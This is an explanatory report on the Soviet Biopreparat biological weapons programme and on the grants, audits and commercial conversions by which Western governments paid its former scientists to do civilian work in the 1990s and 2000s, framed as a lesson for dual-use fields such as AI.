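# Redirecting Soviet bioweapons scientists into civilian work, and what it shows about dual-use expertise such as AI

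## What was Biopreparat, and why did its scientists worry Western governments after 1991?

Biopreparat was a Soviet state agency, founded in 1974, that made medicines and secretly ran much of the largest known biological weapons programme in history. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, the programme lost most of its funding, and tens of thousands of people who had worked in it were left short of pay. Over the following years the United States, the European Union, Japan and a few other governments paid some of them to work on vaccines, medicines, farming and the environment instead, a policy called redirection. Supporters credit the policy with keeping weapons experts away from hostile states, while critics suspect that it kept weapons teams in practice at Western expense. The dispute also matters for other fields where expertise has both civilian and military uses, including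 artificial intelligence.

### A treaty and a secret edict

The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which forbids its members to produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. The Soviet Union ratified the treaty in 1975, the year it took effect, according to *Russia Biological Overview* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit.

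Soviet leaders had already decided to violate the treaty by the time they signed it. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971 and attributes much of it to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, where scientists were learning to engineer genes, and Ovchinnikov seems to have concluded that only the military would pay to close the gap. He supposedly remarked that the Party would never fund ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas allows that the quote may be apocryphal, but several former weapons scientists told him that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons and wanted influence and research money. If they were right, the programme began partly as a way to fund ordinary biology. Twenty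 years later, Western governments funded civilian research at the same institutes to end the weapons work.

Soviet generals had their own reasons for wanting biological weapons. Military intelligence routinely exaggerated American capabilities, and the KGB told weapons scientists in compulsory briefings that the United States was still developing biological weapons. A top-secret edict of 1971 gave military biotechnology high priority and ordered the creation of Biopreparat, which was formally established in April 1974. A second edict that year promoted biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry.

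The evidence for this account of the motives is limited. The Soviet documents remain classified, and the officers who ran the programme have spoken of it only to deny it or to call it defensive. Outsiders have learned about it mostly from Biopreparat's scientists, who lacked the clearance to see how the leadership made its decisions.

Biopreparat took over several factories designed to make civilian products in peacetime and weapons in wartime. Its main research centres were at Obolensk, outside Moscow, at Koltsovo in Siberia (the virology institute known as Vector), in Leningrad and at Lyubuchany, and it had a large production plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Biopreparat was part of a wider complex. The Defence Ministry had its own closed institutes, the Agriculture Ministry worked on weapons against crops and livestock, and the Health Ministry and the Academy of Sciences contributed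 laboratories. Zilinskas (2006) explains in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* that a Defence Ministry directorate gave the institutes their weapons orders, whichever civilian body nominally ran them.

### Why the cover held

Biology is a *dual-use* field, meaning that its knowledge and equipment serve both civilian and weapons purposes. Vaccine makers and weapons makers both need fermenters, secure laboratories, test animals and trained microbiologists. *Biological Weapons* (2000), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, notes that equipment that produces vaccines can also produce weapons, and that research into treating an infection can also help someone who wants to cause one. Jonathan Tucker, an arms control specialist, wrote in *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, that intent largely defines the line between offensive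 and defensive research. A visitor to a Biopreparat institute would have seen more or less what a pharmaceutical institute ought to contain, which would have made its intent hard to judge.

The treaty did little to help because it permits research on dangerous germs for peaceful purposes, including vaccines, and has no provisions for checking compliance. A state that wanted to cheat could present nearly all of its weapons work as peaceful research.

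The Soviet government also used cover stories, which it called "legends", to give every secret activity a peaceful or defensive explanation. If an outsider learned of work on a dangerous virus, the legend was vaccine development. A local official who became curious about a Biopreparat institute would hear that its work was secret because it was defensive. According to Zilinskas, most of the scientists, engineers and technicians did not know the ultimate purpose of their work. For *Toxic Archipelago*, a Stimson Center study, Smithson (1999) interviewed veterans who had arrived on their first day not knowing that they would handle dangerous germs. One man who later directed an institute took about two years to realise that his research was part of a weapons project.

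The cover was also partly true. Biopreparat did make medicines, and by the late 1980s it controlled Soviet production of vaccines and antibiotics. The Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, describes a staff split roughly evenly between developing new weapons and working on cures and antidotes. Many weapons scientists did not have to learn a new trade to move into civilian work, because they had done both for years, sometimes without knowing it. For the same reason, nobody could be sure that a scientist who had moved to vaccines had given up weapons work.

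### Exposure

Western suspicions go back at least to 1979, when an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. The affected neighbourhood lay downwind of a military biological facility. For years, Soviet officials blamed natural causes such as tainted meat, according to the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents.

Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of Biopreparat's institute in Leningrad, was the first insider to talk. In 1989, on a visit to France, he asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. (The National Security Archive dates this to late October, and Zilinskas's 2016 study dates it to March.) British officials flew him to England and spent several years debriefing him, and the public learned his name only in 1994. Britain and the United States protested to Moscow. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (History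 News Network, 2010) describes internal documents that show Soviet leaders debating the cover-up while they rebuffed the protests. In 1992 Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's first deputy director since 1988, left for the United States, where he took the name Ken Alibek. He confirmed that the programme was far larger than Western governments had supposed.

In April 1992 President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in breach of the treaty, and ordered an end to it. That September the Russian government declared the programme over and reported that it had cut funding by 30 per cent and personnel costs by 50 per cent.

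Western officials remained uneasy partly because Russia would not let outsiders into at least four military institutes. Visits to the civilian half of the program could reveal little about the military half. Officials also worried because many of the old managers stayed. Yuri Kalinin, the general who had taken charge of Biopreparat in 1979, still ran it twenty years later, as Smithson noted. Under Vladimir Putin, Yeltsin's successor, Russian officials went back to claiming that the Soviet work had been strictly defensive.

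### How many people

Most estimates of the size of the Soviet bioweapons complex trace back to Alibek, but the figures attributed to him differ. GAO reports that he counted about 50 institutes and 60,000 staff by the late 1980s. Tucker, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives Alibek's total as about 70,000, with some 40,000 in Biopreparat, 15,000 in the military institutes, 10,000 in agriculture and the rest in other bodies. Smithson's total is 65,000, the sum of Tucker's three itemised groups. Estimates for Biopreparat alone range from 30,000 to 40,000. The Federation of American Scientists gave a much lower estimate for the whole complex, 25,000 to 32,000 people in 20 to 30 laboratories.

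Estimates of the workforce vary partly because they count different people. A total can include or leave out the military institutes, the crop and livestock laboratories, the standby factories, and the guards, technicians and clerks, who outnumbered the scientists everywhere. Of Biopreparat's 40,000 employees, only about 9,000 were scientists and engineers. Some employees are also hard to classify, such as those who spent half the week on antibiotics for hospitals or never knew about the weapons. No official Russian register has settled these questions, and where accounts rely on the same witness, their agreement is weak confirmation.

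The risk of weapons spreading depended less on the total headcount than on how many people could really help a foreign programme. A senior official of the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), the Moscow body through which Western governments paid many of the grants, told GAO that as many as 5,000 senior scientists could pose a significant risk and that another 10,000 people had relevant skills. These are the most widely useful figures available, but they are uncertain upper bounds from one official, whose organisation existed to employ such people. The six institutes that GAO's staff visited in December 1999 provide a rough check. Their managers reported 4,500 employees, of whom about 500, or one in nine, were senior scientists with a weapons background. The same ratio in a complex of 60,000 would give somewhat under 7,000, though the six institutes had already shed many of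 their junior staff, which pushes the ratio up.

### The money runs out

Soviet scientists who worked with dangerous germs earned roughly double the average wage, and staff of the weapons institutes had subsidised housing, good health care and long paid holidays. After 1991 government support fell sharply. Managers at Obolensk told GAO that their operating budget fell from about $25 million in 1991 to about $2.5 million in 1999, and that the purchasing power of salaries dropped by more than 75 per cent. Senior scientists at the institutes GAO visited reported earning $40 to $80 a month. Smithson, who did her interviews the same year, was told that government support at Obolensk had fallen to a quarter of its earlier level, so the tenfold drop may not hold on every measure. But she also found two Moscow-area institutes operating on 5 per cent of their Soviet-era funding, and salaries that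 arrived months late or not at all. At one facility near Moscow, unpaid scientists worked through the winter of 1999 in unheated laboratories.

Staff numbers also fell. By Smithson's count, Obolensk went from 3,000 people to 1,200 between 1990 and 1999, and Vector from 4,000 to 2,000. Directors mostly let go of junior and support staff and tried to keep their senior scientists. Tucker reported in Issues in Science and Technology that 54 per cent of all Obolensk staff had left by 1996, but only 28 per cent of those with doctorates. The institutes were therefore smaller and poorer by the late 1990s but still had much of their scientific core. State and Defense Department officials said that Iran and other countries had stepped up their efforts since 1997 to acquire expertise and materials from at least 15 of the institutes.

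Early Western aid favoured nuclear scientists over bioweapons scientists, Smithson recounts, because in the early 1990s only a handful of countries had real nuclear weapons expertise, while every country had microbiologists. The counter-argument was that a microbiology degree is no substitute for experience in a weapons programme. Robert Gates, then director of the CIA, told Congress in 1992 that he worried particularly about "bioweaponeers" whose skills had no civilian counterpart. Several Defense Department officials, and Alibek, later estimated that the Soviet scientists were at least 20 years ahead of the United States in their understanding of biological weapons. But the Soviet programme had easily passed for a drug company, which suggests that many of its skills did have civilian uses. Probably most of what a weapons scientist knows is ordinary microbiology that civilian employers can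 use, and a smaller part has no use outside weapons.

### Three dangers

In public debate in the 1990s, "brain drain" referred to several different worries. Separating them is useful because a policy that reduces one may not reduce another.

*Outflow* means weapons experts, or their help, reaching hostile states or terrorist groups. This could happen without emigration if a scientist took a foreign contract while still at the institute or sold advice by e-mail.

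*Preservation* means that weapons-relevant teams, skills and equipment stay intact at home, where a government could return them to weapons work. The danger comes from the scientists' own state, so even a scientist who never meets a foreigner can contribute to it.

*Diffusion* is the spread of weapons-relevant capability through publications, training, products and trade. It can happen openly and without bad intent. In 1995 a Russian delegation agreed to sell Iraq a large fermentation vessel, which the Iraqis said was for making animal feed. Iraq had used a similar animal-feed plant to make biological weapons before the 1991 Gulf War. Tucker, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, could not establish whether the Russian vessel ever arrived. The new companies that the institutes set up to do business abroad also raised concerns about diffusion, because they made people and equipment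 harder to track.

Grants to Pasechnik's old institute in St Petersburg, formerly Leningrad, lowered the risk of outflow but raised the risk of preservation. The institute's staff fell from 500 in 1990 to 250 in 1999, and Smithson found that ISTC grants had allowed it to rehire a hundred people in the last two years of that period. A wage at home gave those scientists and staff a better reason to turn down an offer from Iran. But the grants also reassembled part of the workforce inside a former weapons institute, in a country whose military laboratories remained closed to outsiders. State and Defense Department officials agreed with GAO that sustained American support might help to preserve Russian weapons skills, but they thought it was more dangerous to leave the institutes without support.

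## How did the Western programmes pay weapons scientists to do civilian work?

Nearly every Western government body that paid bioweapons scientists came to do so through the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC). The United States, Japan, Russia and the European Communities, forerunner of the European Union, signed its founding agreement in Moscow on 27 November 1992. The centre's main purpose, in the words of the agreement, was to give weapons scientists "opportunities to redirect their talents to peaceful activities". The signatories also hoped to solve some technical problems, help Russia towards a market economy and bring its scientists into the international community. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, includes the full text of the agreement in *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996).

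The founders expected the programme to be temporary. The National Research Council panel reported in 1996 that American funding was due to fall to zero by 2003, by which time a growing market economy was supposed to have reduced the danger. The panel thought funding would probably have to continue for longer, and it urged the ISTC to involve more biological and chemical weapons institutes.

The ISTC was slow to open. Russia's parliament resisted the agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons*, a 2002 briefing for the US Congress. The signatories therefore applied it provisionally under a December 1993 protocol, and the ISTC made its first grants in 1994. The Russian parliament had still not ratified it in 2007. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Ukraine founded a sister centre in Kyiv, which began paying for projects in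 1995.

The agreement required every project to have the written consent of the government on whose territory the work would happen. Once Russia had consented, the Western funders and Japan decided by consensus which projects to approve.

### One grant, from proposal to final audit

Suppose that microbiologists at a former Biopreparat institute wanted ISTC money in 1999 to develop a livestock vaccine. Their project leader would write a proposal that named the participants, described the work and its expected results, and listed separate costs for salaries, equipment, materials, travel and overheads. The ISTC's statute required the proposal to describe any commercial results the team expected and to accept audits.

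The Russian government then had to approve the proposal and certify which members of the team were senior weapons scientists. American reviewers relied on this certification, and usually recommended rejecting a project if fewer than half of its scientists were former senior weapons scientists. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) pointed out that the State Department could not independently verify anyone's weapons experience. An institute that was short of money had a reason to overstate how many of its scientists qualified. The need for government approval also limited which scientists the ISTC could reach. By 2001, the four biological institutes under Russia's Defence Ministry had not submitted any proposals.

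A former Soviet bioweapons scientist also criticised the ratio, calling it regrettable in the National Research Council's *Biological Science and Biotechnology in Russia* (2006) and arguing that funders should look at how dangerous each participant's knowledge was. This seems right in principle, since a headcount treats a scientist with rare weapons skills the same as one whose weapons experience was routine. But funders would have needed to know a great deal about each person's past, which the Soviet system had been designed to hide.

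Each funder reviewed the proposals separately. In Washington, the State, Defense and Energy Departments handled about 1,000 a year, covering nuclear, chemical, missile and biological work. Officials checked each proposal for conflicts with American policy, such as an institute's work with Iranian scientists in a sensitive field. Science advisers from the US national laboratories judged the quality of the research with advice from two or three specialists. Another interagency group looked for military uses. It rejected a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, because the same technology could launch several warheads.

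Dual-use risk was harder to judge in biology, where defensive and offensive research look alike. Reviewers could approve a project, ask for changes to lower the risk, or turn it down. They also considered whether a grant would prop up a weapons institute that would otherwise have had to cut back its research.

Grants did not depend on scientific merit alone. Officials told GAO that they might fund a relatively weak project at an institute that particularly worried them. Before the ISTC board met in March 2001, the State Department reviewed 148 proposals, found that 92 met its criteria and had money for 31. At that rate, the vaccine team had about a one in five chance of American support. The statute's deadlines allowed for a decision in roughly three months, but officials told GAO that the American review alone often took many months, because the number of proposals had grown and few staff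 were available to read them.

Before the United States paid for a project, the institute's leaders had to pledge that it would not do offensive weapons research or help others acquire weapons. This ruled out cooperation with terrorist groups and with countries that Washington suspected of seeking such weapons. The State Department said that a breach would immediately affect American aid. The pledge covered the whole institute, including work that auditors of the funded project would never see. But the Americans had to take the institute's word for most of it, and institutes that received no American money made no such pledge.

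ISTC staff next worked with the team to turn the proposal into a contract. The State Department sometimes added conditions at this stage, such as an American collaborator, closer oversight or more travel to the West. The contract barred the institute from making a profit and capped its overheads at about 10 per cent.

The scientists recorded their hours on timesheets, and the institute sent the ISTC a financial report every quarter. The ISTC checked the report, then paid the scientists directly into their personal bank accounts. In 2001 senior weapons scientists received $20 to $22 a day, when the average Russian worker earned about $4. The founding agreement exempted the grants from Russian income tax. Direct payment stopped directors from diverting the salaries, and it probably also showed each scientist who was paying.

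Every American-funded project also had a Western collaborator from a government agency or a company. Collaborators usually met the project's managers at least once a year and kept in touch by e-mail. They were there to improve the science and to notice problems. Unlike an accountant, a collaborator who knew the field could tell whether the results were plausible for the time charged.

The ISTC's own staff, most of them Russian, reviewed each project's finances and progress every quarter. At least once during each project they spent a day at the institute, interviewing scientists in confidence, comparing timesheets with the financial reports and looking at results. The State Department told GAO that most of the technical specialists at the Moscow and Kyiv centres were former weapons scientists themselves. The ISTC released the overhead payment only after a final audit, so the institute could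 lose money if its accounts were in disorder.

The US Defense Department's contract auditors also examined a sample of projects for the State Department. They carried out 84 audits in 1999 and 2000, and took technical experts with them on 44. Most of the problems were small. One scientist on a Ukrainian project had charged for time he spent in hospital, and he paid the money back. Other scientists had recorded their budgeted hours instead of the hours they had worked, and the technical auditors often concluded that they had worked more than they claimed. At one Russian institute, some scientists could not show that they had done the work they charged for, and the State Department stopped funding new projects there until the institute resolved the problem.

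GAO reviewed 35 projects across all weapons fields and found that the centres were following their monitoring procedures. This is reassuring about how the money was spent, but it is weaker evidence that the scientists were not also doing weapons work. Auditors had to give the institutes 20 to 35 days' notice and could inspect only the project itself, so they could not find out what a scientist did during the rest of the year.

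The Defense Department wanted to supervise research on dangerous germs more closely. In 2000 it planned to station a former US military biologist in Moscow. For the most sensitive projects, it also planned to place American scientists inside the institutes, where they would work beside the Russians and see the same results. Each resident scientist would cost about $250,000 a year, and officials thought such posts might eventually take up half of the department's budget for joint research. Russia had not yet agreed to let Americans live and work at the institutes, and the officials told GAO they would not fund the most sensitive projects without such an agreement.

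### Letting other agencies and companies in

The ISTC had set up a legal way to send tax-free money to Russian scientists and audit how they used it, which outside funders lacked. From 1997 other organisations could use this system as "partners". A partner developed, managed and paid for its own project with a Russian institute, while the ISTC handled the administration, including payments to individuals. The US Defense Department's research agencies, the Department of Agriculture, the Department of Health and Human Services and the National Academy of Sciences signed partnership agreements. Companies could join on similar terms.

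Government agencies made more use of the arrangement than companies did. By GAO's count, between 1994 and March 2001 US agencies supplied $25.4 million from outside the main science-centre budget and private firms supplied $9.3 million, in all fields. The firms' share was under 3 per cent of the $328.5 million the two centres had received for projects. A State Department official told the Senate in November 2001 that partners were contributing over $20 million a year to the two centres. If that is right, the figure can only reflect the most recent growth.

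### What the funders wanted

The State Department mainly wanted to keep expertise away from hostile governments and terrorists, so its reviewers cared a lot about how many senior weapons scientists a project employed. It also wanted access to the institutes, and a project gave foreigners a reason to visit regularly. From the late 1990s the department passed some of its money to agencies that knew more about biology and had their own aims.

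The Department of Health and Human Services began its Biotechnology Engagement Program in 1999 and directed the scientists towards urgent public health problems. By February 2007 the programme had 62 active or completed projects, nearly half of them on tuberculosis or HIV/AIDS, according to the National Research Council's *The Biological Threat Reduction Program of the Department of Defense* (2007). The Agriculture Department's research service started its programme in 1998 and wanted work on animal and crop diseases that would also help its own laboratories. In one project, its scientists worked with microbiologists at Obolensk to develop natural proteins that kill a common food-poisoning bacterium in poultry. The Environmental Protection Agency ran a much smaller programme on pollution and other environmental problems.

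The Defense Department ran its work through Cooperative Threat Reduction, the programme Congress created in 1991 to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons. The department paid for locks, fences and inventories at laboratories that stored dangerous germs, and it wanted to destroy surplus weapons plants. It also funded joint research, partly because it hoped the Soviet scientists' long lead in biological weapons would help the United States defend itself. It therefore valued the scientists for some of the same knowledge that the State Department was trying to contain.

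The Energy Department's Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which began in 1994, teamed weapons institutes with American national laboratories and companies to develop commercial products. At first it paid institutes a fixed price for agreed results, and it added direct payments to individuals in late 1999. GAO found in 1999 that just 37 per cent of the programme's money reached the institutes, while 51 per cent went to American laboratories and 12 per cent to support for American companies.

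The State Department's BioIndustry Initiative began after the attacks of September 2001. The National Academies' *Bioengagement Programs Financed by the United States Government* lists two objectives: to convert former bioweapons production plants, with their technology and expertise, to lasting commercial use, and to speed up the development of drugs and vaccines for highly infectious diseases through partnerships between American and Russian scientists. The initiative matched institutes with companies and could help with everything from patents to a product launch. Some of its work still ran through the ISTC in Moscow. For example, the State Department announced a $1.7 million contract for a Boston medical technology centre to collaborate with the ISTC.

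The European Union and Japan had agreed to the same objectives as the United States and paid for a large share of the ISTC. The European Communities set aside 20 million ECU (the predecessor of the euro) for its creation in 1992, according to *Protocol on the establishment of an international science and technology centre*, a notice from CORDIS, the EU's research information service. By March 2001 the United States had paid $126.6 million towards projects at the Moscow centre, the EU $98.3 million and Japan $36.4 million. Norway, South Korea and Switzerland were among the smaller donors.

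These totals cover every kind of weapons scientist, and biology was a small part of at least the American portion. The United States had funded 61 biotechnology projects through the ISTC by the end of 1999, and 590 projects of all kinds through the two centres by the end of 2000. The dates are a year apart, but the figures suggest that roughly one project in ten was biological. This fits Smithson's account, in which early aid favoured nuclear scientists.

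### The sums

American spending on biology started small, at about $20 million between 1994 and 1999 for research projects with former bioweapons institutes. Of this, $8.5 million went through the ISTC and $11.7 million through the Energy Department. If the 37 per cent share held for Energy's biology projects, only about $4.3 million of the department's money reached the institutes.

GAO reported that this spending reached more than 2,200 people. The figure appears to be the sum of 1,655 people on ISTC projects and 570 on Department of Energy projects. Ten institutes took part in both programmes, so the total may count some people twice.

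In late 1997, after Iran and others stepped up efforts to acquire Soviet expertise, the United States decided on a much larger programme. It planned to spend about $220 million between 2000 and 2004, roughly half of it on redirecting scientists to civilian research. The rest included $36 million for biodefence research, $40 million for security and safety at laboratories, and $39 million for closing down weapons facilities, if Russia agreed.

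The available figures for later years come from separate programmes. The Health figure below is the sum of four yearly budgets. The BioIndustry Initiative figure is an emergency appropriation described in the National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013).

| Programme | Years | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 1999–2002 | $34.8 million | Congressional Research Service |
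| Agriculture | 1998–2006 | about $44 million | National Research Council |
| BioIndustry Initiative | start-up money | $30 million | National Research Council |
| Energy | 2003–2007 | over $23 million | National Research Council |

These add up to about $130 million. That total leaves out the Defense Department, the State Department's own ISTC grants and several years of the programmes it covers, but it also includes American agencies' own costs. Even so, the expansion went well beyond the $20 million of the 1990s. By the mid-2000s the US government was budgeting about $40 million a year for biological programmes with Russia.

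As the budgets grew, more of the money went to buildings and equipment. In fiscal year 2006, American agencies spent about $103 million worldwide on preventing the spread of biological weapons. The largest item, at $45.8 million, was the Defense Department's work on laboratory security and disease detection. Joint research, redirection and conversion together received about $30 million, which fell to about $22 million in 2007. By then the State Department was also extending its redirection work to countries outside the former Soviet Union.

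### What a scientist received

The early ISTC figures allow a rough estimate of the cost per scientist. The United States committed $8.5 million to 61 projects with 1,655 participants, or about $139,000 a project and $5,100 a person over the whole period. Senior scientists earned $40 to $80 a month, or $480 to $960 a year, so the average commitment per participant was between five and eleven times a senior scientist's annual salary.

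That average overstates what people took home, since the $8.5 million also covered equipment, materials, travel and overheads. It combines 745 senior weapons scientists with about 910 junior scientists and support staff, who presumably earned less. It also doesn't account for time on the payroll, which ranged from weeks to years, or for European and Japanese money, which helped fund some of the same projects. The figure of 1,655 people is uncertain, because GAO gives it both as the number who received ISTC money in 1999 and as the number in all the project plans since 1994.

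At the 2001 rate of $20 to $22 a day, a senior scientist who worked 174 days, the average in the project plans, would earn between $3,500 and $3,800. That was seven to eight years' salary at the low end of the scale and about four at the high end. But the plans may overstate the time worked, or the average may cover a whole project lasting more than a year. Full-time work for the ISTC was 220 days a year, so 174 days is nearly 80 per cent of a working year, while most of the senior scientists GAO met said they spent between 25 and 75 per cent of their time on the projects. Across all weapons fields, three-quarters of senior scientists on American-funded projects worked 100 days or less in 2000.

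Even 100 days of grant work would have paid at least $2,000, more than twice the best annual salary GAO heard of. Scientists could also keep their regular jobs while working on the grant. Because Russian wages had fallen so low, the ISTC could greatly raise a scientist's income on a modest budget. This advantage shrank as Russia recovered. Around 2006, Finlay, writing for the Stimson Center, put the average pay of senior Russian scientists at about $200 a month. At the 2001 daily rate, 100 days of grant work would then have been worth slightly less than a year's salary.

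## Did the former weapons institutes find paying customers?

The ISTC's founders had expected the grants to be temporary, so the institutes would eventually need paying customers. Some found buyers, mostly in their own region and mostly for products such as animal vaccines, diagnostic kits and enzymes for livestock feed. Western drug companies, which officials had hoped to attract, showed little interest.

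### Stepnogorsk becomes a company

The best documented conversion is at Stepnogorsk in northern Kazakhstan, where Biopreparat had its main anthrax plant. Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov (1999), in *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan*, pieced together its history partly from interviews with Kazakh biotechnology specialists. The plant had about 25 buildings on two square kilometres of steppe, next to a civilian factory called Progress that gave it cover, heat and electricity. In 1991 the weapons plant employed about 800 people, 100 of them researchers. It was meant mainly to produce weapons during a general war, so it had never run at full capacity.

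In 1989 Soviet planners decided to switch some production lines to civilian products such as human insulin and to mothball the rest, but Moscow's funding stopped before they could do so. Kazakhstan then inherited a plant it knew little about, because Moscow had run it directly. In early 1993 the Kazakh government turned it into a joint-stock company, Biomedpreparat, and a Moscow design institute began work on equipment for making insulin and an antibiotic. Meanwhile the company made disposable syringes, plastic goods and the nutrient mixtures in which laboratories grow microbes.

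These products were too expensive to compete. Biomedpreparat had to heat and maintain buildings sized for wartime production and pay a large workforce, which raised the price of every syringe. The Kazakh government contributed about $1 million in 1993 and 1994, too little to rebuild the plant or give all its weapons specialists civilian jobs.

In 1994 the United States helped set up a joint venture between Biomedpreparat and an American firm, Allen & Associates International, to make vitamins, antibiotics and other medicines. The US government put in $2.8 million and the firm about $3 million. The venture collapsed, mainly because Biomedpreparat had not paid its bills and the supplier cut off the plant's utilities. New medicines take years to earn anything, and the plant had to pay for heating in the meantime. The partners had also signed contracts before properly evaluating each other, and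 they worked together badly. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Kazakhstan Biological Chronology* (2009) similarly attributes the failure to mismanagement and poor infrastructure.

The Kazakh government stopped funding the conversion in 1995. Biomedpreparat, which had already sold unused equipment to pay some of its debts, halted production, cut the power and sent workers on forced leave. A government committee reviewed the company in 1996 and drafted a decree that had no effect.

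American specialists who inspected the site in 1997 concluded that its buildings would need heavy investment to meet international quality standards for making medicines. The plant could still make products that did not require sterile conditions, such as ethanol and biological insecticides. But the 1993 plan had depended on pharmaceuticals, so little of it was still feasible.

That year the company began to split into small partnerships that could pay their own wages and taxes. By 1998 it had seven, including one joint venture, with 113 employees. The largest made probiotics and employed 52 people, the syringe maker employed 31, and another sold off the plant's unused equipment. Not counting anyone still on the parent company's payroll, the new businesses employed about one-seventh as many people as the plant had in 1991.

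### Taking the plant apart

By then the American government was focused on ensuring that nobody could use the plant for weapons again. In March 1996 its officials offered to survey the site and to dismantle or destroy any equipment that still posed a risk, and they discussed converting the rest. The two governments signed a dismantling contract that December. By 2000 the United States had provided $4 million, according to GAO, and the site's managers were asking for up to $10 million more to destroy the production facility completely. The Defense Department dismantled two of the most important buildings in 2006, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Joint Stock Company “Biomedpreparat-Engineering Center”*.

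The dismantling achieved its security purpose but did little for employment. Defense officials said it had gone relatively smoothly and credited good relations with Kazakhstan and a formal agreement allowing the work. Some of the equipment on the agreed list was dual-use, and a civilian manufacturer might have wanted it, although most of the plant's equipment had stood untouched for years because nobody could afford to use it.

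By 2001, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, American law also barred the Defense Department's Cooperative Threat Reduction programme from paying for economic conversion. The department could pay to dismantle a weapons plant but not to turn it into a business. The programme had supported the failed joint venture of 1994, so Congress had presumably tightened the rules since then.

One small part of the site did find work. In February 1998 the United States supplied $750,000 of analytical equipment for a new laboratory there to measure contamination. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency also helped staff from the weapons plant set up an organisation that sold environmental and commercial analysis, which seems to have grown out of the same laboratory. Kalmykov's conference abstract, *A Conversion Program Success Story*, describes the organisation as a commercial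 company that employed former weapons scientists and could help foreign firms sell scientific services in Central Asia. The abstract says the company had trouble deciding what products and services to offer, and gives no figures for staff, customers or income. The dismantling programme needed contamination testing, so the laboratory had a natural first customer.

Kazakh officials were less satisfied. The government received several million dollars, but the foreign investment pledged for the conversion never came, according to Eurasianet's *Kazakhstan's Stepnogorsk*, a feature by a local resident. Several industrial companies now have warehouses on the site. This is consistent with Kalmykov's account, because a laboratory company can do well on a site where the main plant has failed. Biomedpreparat survived for some time as a maker of syringes and enzyme preparations. In 2006 the Kazakh government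 published a plan under which Biomedpreparat's facilities might produce some 50 items, including antibiotics, which were also in the 1993 plan.

### The Energy Department tries to sell products

In Russia, Western governments mostly funded products rather than plants. The Energy Department's Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which had a commercial aim from the start, funded 53 biotechnology projects in Russia, Kazakhstan and Ukraine between 1994 and 1999. None had led to a commercial product when GAO reviewed the programme in 1999.

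This verdict came early, since most of the growth in projects had happened since 1996 and three years is a short time to develop a medicine. But the programme's officials accepted that their method was part of the problem. Until then, an American national laboratory had usually done basic research with a former Soviet institute, and neither was in business to sell products. From fiscal year 2000 the programme favoured larger projects in which an American company agreed to pay part of the development cost. Congress also limited the national laboratories to 35 per cent of the programme's money, down from the 51 per cent that GAO had found. Federal law, reproduced in OpenJurist's *50 USC 2562*, requires the Energy Secretary to end any project that is unlikely to reach its commercial objective.

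Because the companies had to contribute half the cost, they were likely to pick products they thought they could sell. But they could contribute services instead of cash, which was weaker evidence that they saw a market than cash would have been.

Later results were better. The National Research Council reported in 2013 that about 20 per cent of the Energy Department's projects counted as commercial successes, at a typical cost of $700,000 over two years. For biology projects alone, the figure was 25 per cent. Both percentages came from the United States Industry Coalition, an association of the American companies that took part, which had an interest in a high count. The coalition estimated that the biology projects had created over 700 lasting jobs and brought American and former Soviet companies more than $70 million in combined revenue.

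Even on these figures, the business was small. The coalition put total investment in all fields at over $280 million and said that about a third of it, or roughly $93 million, went to the biological sciences. After as much as 18 years, the biology projects had earned less revenue than the participants had invested. The 700 jobs, some of which were probably in America, were also few compared with the up to 15,000 people with worrying skills whom an ISTC official had counted in 2000.

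The Energy Department gave the National Research Council a list of biology projects that the department considered successful. These are some of them, with their status in about 2012.

| Institutes | American partner | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamaleya Institute and Moscow State University | New Horizon Diagnostics | Devices that detect biological contamination | A new company, Lumtek, sold them in Russia, Ukraine and France |
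| Biochimmash | Dye Seed Ranch | Microbes that break down spilled oil, and a plant growth accelerator | A spin-off, Bioprogress, sold both to oil companies and farmers |
| Russian Research Center for Molecular Diagnostics and Therapeutics, and others | New Horizon Diagnostics | Antibody tests for dangerous infections | On sale in Russia and the European Community |
| Institute of Highly Pure Biopreparations, St Petersburg, and an influenza institute | Isonics | A decontamination method for hospitals | Passed a trial at a US Army medical centre, patents pending |
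| Institutes in Kamchatka, Pushchino, Georgia and Uzbekistan | Diversa | Enzymes from newly discovered microbes | Diversa sold an enzyme to paper makers |

The antibody tests made the most direct use of the weapons institutes' knowledge. Obolensk, once a centre of Biopreparat's research on bacteria, independently checked the kits for anthrax, plague and tularemia. At the other extreme, the Russian side of the Diversa project collected environmental samples on the Kamchatka peninsula and exported them to San Diego, where the company's own researchers screened the microbes. Diversa needed access to an unusual landscape more than experience of weapons work. The St Petersburg institute, which Pasechnik had once directed, had a product that worked in an American trial but had not yet gone on sale.

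### Berdsk and the BioIndustry Initiative

The State Department used its BioIndustry Initiative to reach the large production plants that research grants had mostly missed. The initiative's main achievement was helping to convert the Sibbiopharm plant at Berdsk in Siberia between 2006 and 2010. The plant had several fermenters large enough to worry Western governments. Engineers dismantled these, renovated some of the premises and installed new equipment, while consultants advised the managers on the commercial side. Sibbiopharm then made animal feed premixes, biopesticides and enzymes for alcohol production. In 1997, American specialists had thought Stepnogorsk could make similar products, none of which needs a sterile factory. Berdsk, unlike Stepnogorsk, received money for modernisation as well as dismantling.

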